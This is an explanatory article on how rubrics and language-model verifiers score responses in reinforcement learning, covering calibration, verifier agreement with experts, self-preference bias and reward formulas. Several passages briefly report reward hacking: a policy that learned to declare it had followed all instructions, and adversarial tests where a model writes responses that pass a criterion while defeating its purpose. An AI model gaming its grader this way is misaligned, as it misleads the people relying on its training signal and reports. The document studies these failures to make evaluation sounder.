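A criterion can seem clear to two experts and still confuse the language model that applies it. Surge therefore tests every ComplexConstraints criterion on a verifier before using it, in a procedure it calls calibration:

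1. The author drafts the criterion and grades a reference response by hand.
2. The verifier grades the same response.
3. If the verdicts differ, the author looks for ambiguous wording, revises the criterion and tries again.
4. Once they agree, the author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes.
5. The verifier grades the edited response, and its verdict should change too.

In the filename example, the author could start with a reply that takes everything after the final dot. The verifier should mark the criterion about returning the whole extension as met. The author would then change the reply to take the last three characters, and the verdict should change to "no". If it stays "yes", the verifier may be responding to the general topic or to the reply's confident tone. The last two steps are useful because a verifier that approved everything would pass the first test whenever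 the reference response was good.

Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that failed calibration. It required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the verifier flagged the words "his heart". Both words start with "h", but few readers would call that alliteration. The criterion's author revised it to specify the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. After that, the verifier's judgments matched the author's on both the original poem and the edited one.

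The procedure is sensible and takes fairly little effort, but it tests each criterion on only a few responses. During training, the policy may write thousands, including kinds that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. A lab that switches to another verifier should repeat the test, since different models may apply the same wording differently. Mehta and colleagues do not establish how much calibration contributes to their training results compared with their other design choices.

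*PReMISE* uses a more adversarial test. One model tries to write a response that scores well on a criterion but violates the criterion's purpose, and a second model grades it. The attempt counts as a success only if the grade is high and a further check confirms the violation. This test more closely resembles the reward hacking that can occur in training.

Tkachenko and colleagues also test whether a criterion favors better responses. They collect five responses from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, and have the verifier judge each response three times. They then calculate:

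edge = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

If the stronger model meets a criterion 80% of the time and the weaker one 33%, the edge is 47 percentage points. A negative edge means that the weaker model does better, which may indicate a faulty criterion, and the method removes any criterion with an edge below −10 points. But the stronger model isn't better in every respect. Shen and colleagues, who used a similar filter earlier, warn that this kind of filter can fail where people prefer caution or brevity. A lab that applied it automatically might delete a criterion that tests for the weakness the lab wanted to fix.

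Another test checks for missing criteria. A model generates a response written to satisfy the entire rubric, and a reviewing model that sees only the task and the response looks for anything important left out. The method then turns relevant omissions into new criteria.

### Adjusting the difficulty

A prompt is most useful for training when the responses of the model being trained earn different scores. For ComplexConstraints, the writers grade leading models' responses as they work, and can revise a prompt that turns out to be too easy or too hard. Shen and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half the criteria.

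Long rubrics are hard to satisfy completely. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, and the chances are independent, it will meet all of them 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With 40 criteria, this falls to 13%.

This helps explain the low scores on the ComplexConstraints benchmark, which passes a response only if it meets every criterion. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of tasks, and five of the 18 models passed fewer than 5%. A low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that most of a response is bad. With about 21 criteria per task, a model that met roughly 96% of the individual criteria would pass only about 40% of tasks, if its failures were independent.

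AdvancedIF uses the same strict standard, but its rubrics are shorter. When He and colleagues published it in November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score, 77.9%. By August 2026, the highest score listed on Mercor's website was 86.7%. As models improve, more such prompts become too easy to teach them much, so labs need harder ones.

### How other expert rubrics compare

HealthBench, PRBench, ProfBench and Mercor's APEX all rely on professionals, but they differ greatly in size:

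| Benchmark | Authors | Tasks | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (OpenAI) | 262 physicians | 5,000 conversations | 48,562, or about 10 per task |
| PRBench (Scale AI) | 182 legal and financial professionals | 600 in finance, 500 in law | 19,356, or about 18 per task |
| ProfBench (NVIDIA) | 38 scientists and business professionals | 80 | About 2,450, or 31 per task |
| APEX (Mercor) | About 100 experts | 200 at launch | About 29 per task |

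PRBench's legal experts have law degrees, and its financial experts have a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, and the team discouraged exam-style questions. ProfBench's experts wrote tasks that they might give a junior colleague. These tasks usually require a report of several pages.

Each ProfBench task took 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt and rubric and grading three responses. At the earlier estimate of roughly $127 an hour for Mercor's clients, a task would cost $1,270 to $2,540, before any separate charge for review. NVIDIA banned the use of language models at every stage. It also limited each person to five tasks so that a few people's habits wouldn't dominate.

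Mercor later expanded APEX to 100 test cases for each of four jobs, and GPT-5 scored 67.0% on this version (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index*). For the separate agent benchmark, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues released all 480 tasks with their rubrics and ideal outputs (2026, *APEX-Agents*). This lets outsiders inspect the criteria but also makes it easier for a lab to train on them.

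PRBench reports 93.9% agreement from a final check in which an independent expert accepted or rejected each criterion. This is good evidence that most of the criteria are reasonable, but weaker evidence that experts agree about what belongs in a rubric. Accepting a colleague's criterion is easier than thinking of it independently, and a vote on the existing criteria can't measure what the author left out.

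ProfBench reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 for agreement on whether responses met the criteria, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This figure doesn't show that the experts would have chosen the same criteria.

A stricter test would compare rubrics that two experts wrote separately for the same prompt. He et al. did something similar, comparing rubrics from a model they had trained with rubrics written by experts. The model scored 0.790 on a measure that combines the share of its criteria that the experts had also written with the share of the experts' criteria that it found. It's hard to tell whether 0.790 is good without the same figure for a second human expert. If two experts scored only 0.8 against each other, the model would be almost as close to an expert as another expert is.

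High agreement also isn't enough to make a rubric useful. Snorkel AI argues that a rubric should both produce consistent verdicts and predict what the people relying on the system value. These aims can conflict. Experts will almost always agree on whether a legal memo has numbered headings and may often disagree on whether its advice is prudent, but a client probably cares much more about the advice.

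## How does a model decide whether a criterion is met, and how often is it right?

A verifier is usually an ordinary language model with instructions for grading. It reads the prompt, the response and one or more criteria, then writes a short explanation and a yes or no for each criterion. The best models agree with human experts about as often as the experts agree with one another. Weaker models can be much less reliable, and they typically err by marking criteria as met when they aren't.

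### What the verifier receives and returns

Mahmoud and colleagues published the instructions that all their verifiers followed. The verifier receives the prompt, with any earlier conversation, as well as the response and the numbered criteria. For each number it returns an explanation and "true" or "false". The instructions also settle some questions that a criterion's wording can leave open:

- If a criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them.
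- If a criterion gives examples after "such as", "for example" or "including", the response doesn't need every example.
- If a criterion describes a fault, "true" means that the response has the fault.

Under the last rule, a concise response gets "false" for the criterion "Is overly verbose", which is the good result. The rule about examples can conflict with what an expert meant. A doctor who writes "lists warning signs such as fever, confusion and a stiff neck" may want all three, but the verifier can accept fever alone.

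*RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, shows its verifier one criterion at a time and requires the reason before the verdict. A reason written first can influence the verdict instead of only defending it afterwards. The method also tells the verifier to ignore an answer's "claims of compliance" and judge what the answer does. This guards against the trick Meta's policy learned, which was to declare that it had followed all the instructions.

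Meta's verifier judges the whole rubric at once and adds an overall "yes" if the response passes every criterion. He and colleagues include a set of verdicts on one reply to the Ozarks request:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five to eight hikes | Yes | The reply has eight hikes |
| 2. Headers in bold, italics and underlining | No | The headers are only bold |
| 3. One to three short paragraphs per hike | Yes | Each hike has two |
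| 4. Hikes run from shortest to longest | Yes | The order is correct |
| 5. Each section ends with the time | Yes | Every hike has a time |
| 6. Times follow the pattern "Xhrs Xmins" | Yes | Every time follows it |
| 7. New trails replace two earlier ones | Yes | Different trails appear instead |

The reply meets six of the seven criteria, so its overall verdict is "no". A human expert wrote these verdicts and reasons to train a verifier, and they show what Meta wanted the model to produce. The expert's reason for criterion 5 is incomplete. It mentions that every hike has a time, but not whether the time comes at the end of each section, as the criterion requires. The expert may well have checked the position too, but a model that learned to copy the written reason might accept a time anywhere in the section.

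### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric

A lab can send the verifier a whole rubric in one call, as Meta and Scale AI did, or make a separate call for each criterion. Grading sixteen responses on ten criteria takes 16 calls with the first method and 160 with the second.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two methods on 5,003 verdicts for which they had human judgments. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They attribute the smaller increase in cost mainly to the text the models write, since the models reason about every criterion either way.

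The choice of model affected the cost much more. With separate calls, Luna's verdicts cost $1.84 in total and Gemini's cost $20.59. At those rates, grading sixteen responses to each of 20,000 prompts on ten criteria would cost about $1,200 with Luna and $13,000 with Gemini.

Neither method was consistently more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models on nine sets of responses, which gave 27 comparisons. Only four showed a clear difference, and each method was more accurate in two of them. On the two sets that used only yes-or-no criteria, the methods never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried judging each medical criterion separately, and agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

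But averages can be similar even when many verdicts change. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a verdict can be influenced by the other criteria in the same call. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together. Because most responses had many criteria, all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses.

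The paper uses the verdicts from judging each criterion separately as the standard and trains models to match them, because they hardly change from one run to the next. These verdicts can still be wrong, though. Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference model, GPT-4.1, slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0%) than when it judged the whole rubric at once (81.5%). The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged the whole rubric at once (77.3%, against 72.9% separately).

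Judging each criterion in a separate call may help more when the material is long. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on research reports and records of coding sessions, and found that judging several criteria at once saved effort but reduced accuracy. For short replies, a lab probably loses little by sending the whole rubric in one call.

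### How Meta trained its own verifier

Meta first tried giving the grading instructions to an existing model, but He and colleagues found that this didn't produce the best results. They therefore trained Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's own models, to grade. For the training data, annotators hired through Surge AI decided whether each response met the criteria, one at a time, and explained each decision.

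The model first learned to reproduce the annotators' verdicts and reasons through supervised training on about 5,000 prompts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, it wrote its own reasons and verdicts, and its reward was the share of verdicts that matched the expert's. This stage is a form of RLVR because a program can check whether two yes-or-no verdicts match.

Simple agreement can flatter a lenient verifier. On the Ozarks reply, a verifier that approved everything would match the expert on six of seven criteria and earn a reward of 0.86. F1 scores can reveal this problem because they treat the two kinds of verdict separately. For "met" verdicts:

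F1 = 2 × correct "met" verdicts ÷ (2 × correct "met" verdicts + false credits + wrong rejections)

A wrong rejection is a "not met" verdict on a criterion that the response does meet. The formula for "not met" verdicts has the same form, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A perfect verifier scores 1. Suppose that a set of responses meets 80 of 100 criteria:

| Verifier | Agreement | F1 for "met" | F1 for "not met" | Macro-F1 |
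|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gets 70 of the 80 met and 14 of the 20 unmet criteria right | 84% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The two verifiers have similar agreement scores and similar F1 scores for "met", but their macro-F1 scores differ clearly. Macro-F1 also helps when most criteria are unmet, which is why *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses it.

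He and colleagues tested Meta's verifier on human verdicts that they had kept out of training:

| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick before training | 0.515 |
| After supervised training | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 0.723 |

Training brought Maverick level with o3-mini, and about two-thirds of the improvement came from the supervised stage. The scores are reported as an average F1, but He and colleagues don't say what they averaged, so these scores are best compared only with one another. The test data came from the same collection as the training data, so the verifier might do worse on other kinds of prompts.

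### Comparing verifiers with stronger models

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use verdicts from stronger models as the reference. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible verifiers on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The responses came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model they had not yet trained on rubrics. Their reference was the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

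| Verifier | Medical agreement | Medical false credit | Medical wrong rejections | Science agreement | Science false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

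The error figures are shares of all verdicts, so the three medical figures in each row add up to 100%. The false-credit figures are therefore lower than the chance that an unmet criterion passes. If the responses met 30% of the medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B would have approved 53% of the unmet ones (37.1 ÷ 70), and GPT-5 about 6%. False credit, often the more harmful error in training, made up 97% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's medical errors.

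A model's size is a poor guide to its reliability as a verifier. GPT-OSS-20B came close to GPT-5, although it is much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B and, judging by their names, smaller than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Reliability can also vary by subject. GPT-4o-mini gave false credit about twice as often in science as in medicine. Labs may still choose GPT-4o-mini because it costs much less to run than GPT-OSS-120B.

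These error rates may not hold during training, when the policy can learn to write the kinds of responses that its verifier misjudges.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with experts who had judged responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and about as many in science. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the verifiers the panel was supposed to check, did about the same on this test, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports the claim that it was weaker, though the gap may be smaller than the comparison with the panel suggests.

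In the main comparison, each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. This is reassuring only if the models don't make the same mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch provide some evidence that they do. They compared language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict and write no explanation. One, Jev, judged all 5,003 cases for about six cents. It matched human verdicts on 81.0% of yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and 77.1% on HealthBench, compared with 76% to 79% and 70% to 80% for the three language models.

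Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the HealthBench verdicts where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the physicians. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict in 32 of 36 cases. On criteria with graded levels, they repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. Still, models can agree on a verdict because they tend to make the same mistakes, and adding another similar model to a panel may not reveal them.

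### How often human experts agree

Experts often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, which limits how often any verifier's verdicts can match theirs. If two physicians give opposite verdicts, the verifier can match only one of them.

OpenAI tested HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 responses. The verdicts covered 34 criteria that recur across conversations, and GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical answers, repeated the test on 3,000 of the responses and got 0.707.

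*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among physicians, at a rate of about 22.5%, and not a weakness of the model. Physicians' macro-F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 by theme. Other tests using HealthBench data also put model graders near the physicians' level. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. On a 52-case subset in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians 0.728.

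Disagreement among physicians can hardly explain every low score, however. Rao and Callison-Burch had opinions from at least three physicians on each of 50 HealthBench verdicts. Individual physicians matched their colleagues about 87% of the time. When the models judged the whole rubric at once, Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly equaled that rate, but Luna reached only 63%. The 50 verdicts concern just 20 responses, so the exact gap between Luna and the physicians is uncertain.

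A verifier with the same F1 as a physician may still be a worse source of reward. Physicians' mistakes may partly cancel out when many physicians grade many prompts, but a single verifier that tends to accept vague answers will train the policy to give vaguer answers on every prompt.

How often experts agree also depends on the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* adapts HealthBench for Japan, and the two physicians assigned to each case agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.512, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers had first removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or needed missing information. They also trained the annotators, and the labeling took about 500 hours. Clear criteria and training probably explain much of the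 difference, but excluding subjective criteria also makes the task easier.

A judge model's score also depends on which experts it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, collected 82,500 verdicts from each of two groups of physicians, the first mostly residents and the second more senior doctors. Its own judge model scored 0.844 in macro-F1 against the first group and 0.808 against the second.

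Verifiers also seem to perform worse on specialist material. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared several verifiers' verdicts with human ones on 500 everyday and 500 expert prompts. The verifiers' average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.811 on the everyday prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones.

Length can cause problems too. Peng and colleagues' research reports averaged about 7,100 tokens and their coding records about 49,400. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a verifier recognizes and the share of unmet criteria that it recognizes:

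| Verifier | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The best models were therefore about as accurate as people, while Llama-3.1-8B was almost useless on the reports.

A verifier can give a plausible but wrong verdict by judging something other than the criterion. In one coding case, an assistant had secret instructions not to reveal passwords or mention the rule against revealing them. When a user asked for a password, the assistant refused but mentioned the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its secret instructions. The verifier answered "yes" because the assistant had protected the password, but the correct answer was "no" because the assistant had disclosed the rule.

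### When the same response gets a different verdict

A verifier may give different verdicts on the same response if it is run twice. The study of interference between criteria found that Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch resent identical whole-rubric requests, between 7.4% and 13.8% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Most of these criteria had graded levels, which leave more room for small changes. On the yes-or-no chemistry criteria, about 5% of verdicts changed.

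Random changes are less dangerous than consistent errors because they don't keep rewarding the same flaw. But GRPO can magnify them on a single prompt. Suppose four replies to the Ozarks request each meet five criteria, and the verifier randomly credits one reply with a sixth. That reply's advantage becomes about +1.73, and the others' about −0.58. The credited reply's advantage is larger than the best reply's was in the earlier example, where the replies really differed, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small here.

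The order of the criteria can also affect the verdicts. When the researchers shuffled the criteria in HealthBench rubrics, Qwen3-32B kept the same verdict on 90.0% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B on 78.3%. Peng and colleagues found that weaker verifiers were also more sensitive to changes in the wording of their instructions, so a lab using one to save money has more to test before relying on it.

### Favor toward a model's own family

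Verifiers sometimes favor responses from themselves or from related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models on tasks where a program could establish the correct verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio can be this large partly because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve models favored their own responses, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

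HealthBench has no program that checks whether a response meets a criterion, so Pombal and colleagues compared each verifier's judgments with the majority vote of five models. Self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. Criteria that describe faults and criteria about communication were especially prone to this bias. A few models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were stricter with their own responses.

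Other evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranking medical answers placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. But ranking involves comparing answers, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in comparisons than in yes-or-no grading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no clear favoritism when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers with rubrics, but a test of two models can't rule out favoritism in others.

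Self-preference is most obviously a problem when a lab compares its model with a competitor's. In GRPO, a bonus that goes to every response in a group cancels out, but a verifier could still give higher scores to the responses most like its own writing. The experiment by He and colleagues at Meta carried some risk of this because the policy and the verifier both started as Llama 4 Maverick. They used OpenAI's o3-mini rather than Maverick to grade the trained policy on AdvancedIF.

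## How are the yes-or-no verdicts turned into one reward?

The most common reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. A lab can also reward only responses that meet every criterion, average these two rewards, or ask the verifier for a single overall score. The choice affects which responses training reinforces and whether the policy learns anything from a difficult prompt. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which rule works best, partly because they used different tasks and verifiers.

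### The basic formulas

Let vᵢ be 1 if the verifier marks criterion i as met and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be that criterion's weight. The symbol Σ means a sum over all the criteria in the rubric. The weighted share, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, is:

R = Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward R between 0 and 1, so a rubric with thirty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than one with seven. If all the weights are equal, R is the fraction of criteria met.

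He and colleagues used a stricter rule, the all-or-nothing reward:

R = 1 if every vᵢ is 1, and 0 otherwise

They also tried a half-and-half mixture:

R = ½ × all-or-nothing reward + ½ × fraction of criteria met

The Ozarks reply with bold-only headers met six of its seven criteria. Its reward depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction met | 6 ÷ 7 | 0.86 |
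| All-or-nothing | One criterion is unmet | 0 |
| Half-and-half | (0 + 0.86) ÷ 2 | 0.43 |

Gunjal and colleagues also tested implicit aggregation, in which the verifier gives the response one overall rating instead of a separate verdict on each criterion. The verifier reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). It then rates the response from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. In symbols, R = f(prompt, response, rubric), where f is the verifier. Calculating the Ozarks reply's reward under this method would require running the verifier.

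### Rewards with negative weights

The weighted share needs an adjustment when some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. In the version that *RAR^2* (2026) gives, faults subtract from the top of the fraction, but only positive weights count in the divisor:

R = Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each fault that a response avoids:

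R = [Σ₊ wᵢvᵢ + Σ₋ |wᵢ|(1 − vᵢ)] ÷ Σ |wᵢ|

Here Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ covers those with negative weights, and |wᵢ| is the weight without its sign. Suppose a rubric has two merits worth 5 and 3 points and one fault worth −2:

| Response | Faults subtract | Avoided faults earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Has the 5-point merit, avoids the fault | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Has the 5-point merit and the fault | 0.38 | 0.50 |
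| Has neither merit, avoids the fault | 0 | 0.20 |
| Has neither merit, has the fault | −0.25 | 0 |

GRPO would treat the two formulas identically, even though the second gives an empty response 0.20. In this example, the second reward is always 0.8 times the first, plus 0.2. GRPO removes the added 0.2 when it subtracts the group's average, and removes the 0.8 when it divides by the standard deviation.

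This equivalence fails if a lab raises negative rewards to zero, as in the standard formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. The last two responses in the table would then both get 0, so training couldn't distinguish the one with the fault from the one without it.

It is easy to give a criterion's weight the wrong sign. One of Gunjal and colleagues' published medical rubrics gives a weight of −1 to a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks", which is correct because the criterion describes a fault. A science rubric gives the same weight to a pitfall saying that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which would penalize responses that avoid the mistake.

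Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9 in their weighted sums, explaining that these criteria were worded positively. That weight suits the science example, but it would reward the fault in the medical example unless they reworded that criterion first. Such a mistake could matter, because pitfalls make up about 13% of the medical criteria and 15% of the science criteria.

### What GRPO learns from each rule

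Suppose that four responses to a prompt meet 9, 8, 6 and 5 of its 10 equally weighted criteria. The average is 7 criteria and the standard deviation is about 1.58:

| Criteria met | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | +1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | +0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.26 | 0 | 0 |

The fractional reward separates the four responses, whereas the policy learns nothing from the all-or-nothing reward. The half-and-half mixture halves each fractional reward, but GRPO cancels the halving when it divides by the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore the same as with the fractional reward.

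The mixture behaves differently once a response is perfect. Suppose the best response meets all ten criteria and the others stay the same:

| Criteria met | Advantage, fractional | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.43 | +1.73 | +1.70 |
| 8 | +0.39 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| 5 | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.79 |

The response that meets eight criteria now has a positive advantage only under the fractional rule. The mixture therefore matches the fractional reward on prompts where no response meets every criterion, and moves much closer to the all-or-nothing reward on prompts where one does.

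GRPO also limits the effect of weights. If every response in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward and doesn't change how the responses rank, however large its weight. A lab can make "gives the correct dose" worth ten points, but on prompts where every response gives the correct dose, training will depend on the criteria with smaller weights.

### How verifier errors affect the reward

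Suppose a verifier gets 8% of its verdicts wrong, roughly the rate at which GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the reference panel, and its errors are independent. It would then get all seven verdicts on an Ozarks reply right 56% of the time (0.92⁷). With twenty criteria, it would get them all right only 19% of the time (0.92²⁰).

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a response that meets every criterion in the longer rubric would therefore be rewarded only 19% of the time. If a policy wrote sixteen such responses, training would reinforce about three and push the policy away from the other thirteen. Undeserved rewards would be much rarer. A response that misses one criterion would be rewarded only about 1.6% of the time, because the verifier would have to wrongly credit that criterion and judge the other nineteen correctly.

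The fractional reward changes less with each verifier error. A perfect response to the twenty-criterion rubric would average 0.92, with individual scores typically within about 0.06 of that. A response that misses one criterion would average 0.88, so it would often score higher than a perfect one. But a response that misses ten would average 0.50 and almost always score lower.

So the all-or-nothing reward errs mostly by withholding rewards that responses deserve, while the fractional reward makes small differences between responses harder to detect. Neither rule helps with the verifier's repeated errors, because a response with a flaw that the verifier always accepts can earn full marks under both.

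### Meta's comparison

He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with each of the three rules and tested the results on AdvancedIF, which passes only replies that meet every criterion:

| Reward used in training | Single-message instructions | Carried-over instructions | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
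| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half-and-half | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

The paper gives the average score for the half-and-half mixture as 55.7%, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%. The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 also gives 55.7%. This is probably a copying error, since 55.7% is also the score for single-message instructions. The paper describes the mixture as falling between the other two rules, but if the three category scores are right, it did slightly worse than both.

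The all-or-nothing reward had the highest average, but the fractional reward scored 8 points higher on carried-over instructions, the largest category. On single-message instructions, the model trained with the fractional reward scored almost 11 points lower than before training. The average gives the three categories equal weight even though they differ in size. Weighting every dialogue equally would give 57.3% for all-or-nothing and 55.3% for fractional, which shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to 2. The paper's main results come from single training runs, and this comparison probably does too, so a second run might change the ranking.

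He and colleagues suggest two explanations. The all-or-nothing reward matches how AdvancedIF scores replies, and the fractional reward may be noisier because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria. The earlier calculation only partly supports the second explanation, since an all-or-nothing reward can also be very noisy.

Another possible reason is that the team added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as self-praise and one against replies that stop mid-sentence. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a reply that fails either one loses the whole reward. Under the fractional rule, if the rubric has seven other criteria, the reply loses only one-ninth. A policy could recover that loss if its self-praise led the verifier to pass the reply on another criterion.

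### When complete success is rare

Surge AI had the opposite experience with long office tasks, which involved tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and file systems and usually took 25 to 40 or more turns. When training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, it at first rewarded only fully completed tasks. Under that rule, the model earned a reward in at least one of four attempts on 16.8% of the training tasks, and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did so on 2.4%. When Surge switched to rewarding the fraction of criteria met, the larger model's figure rose to 82.7%.

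These figures measure how many tasks produced a reward, but some of those tasks may have taught the model nothing, because it can't learn from a task when every attempt earns the same reward. Surge also reports that the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.51. The 0.30 can't come from the same attempts as the 16.8%, because with all-or-nothing rewards the average can't be higher than the share of tasks with at least one success.

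Surge doesn't compare finished models trained with the two rewards. It also added a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, because most tasks were too hard for the original model. Its results are good evidence that partial credit makes more tasks usable, but they don't show how much partial credit improved the final model.

### One overall score

In a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues compared explicit and implicit aggregation by training Qwen2.5-7B with each, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The explicit method was a weighted sum that gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The implicit method, a single overall rating, did best across HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They say that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

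They also tested whether labels such as "essential" and "optional" helped, using 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Complete, with labels | 37.2% |
| Complete, without labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The labels didn't improve the result, and keeping only the essential criteria seems to have hurt it. These differences are small, though, and a gap of one or two points may be chance. What appears to be the same setup as the first row scored 35.9% elsewhere in the paper. A capable verifier may be able to tell which criteria are important without labels, but weights could still matter in a weighted sum, where nothing else reflects each criterion's importance.

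An overall rating can account for how criteria depend on one another. For example, a clear explanation of a drug dose is of little use if the dose is wrong, but a simple sum still includes the points for the explanation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) tries to fix this while still using a sum, by mapping which criteria depend on which and adjusting their scores before adding them up.

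The overall rating doesn't show which criteria a response failed or how much each one counted. The verifier may also give credit for a confident tone or attractive formatting, even when these aren't in the rubric. With only ten possible ratings, responses that differ somewhat in quality will often tie.

### Using the verifier's confidence

Ties are also common when a lab counts yes-or-no verdicts. The lab can avoid them by using the probabilities the verifier assigns to "yes" and "no", so that a confident "yes" adds more to the reward than an uncertain one. But Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that criteria with equal weights then have unequal influence. If the verifier is usually certain about word counts and unsure about tone, word counts will affect the reward more.

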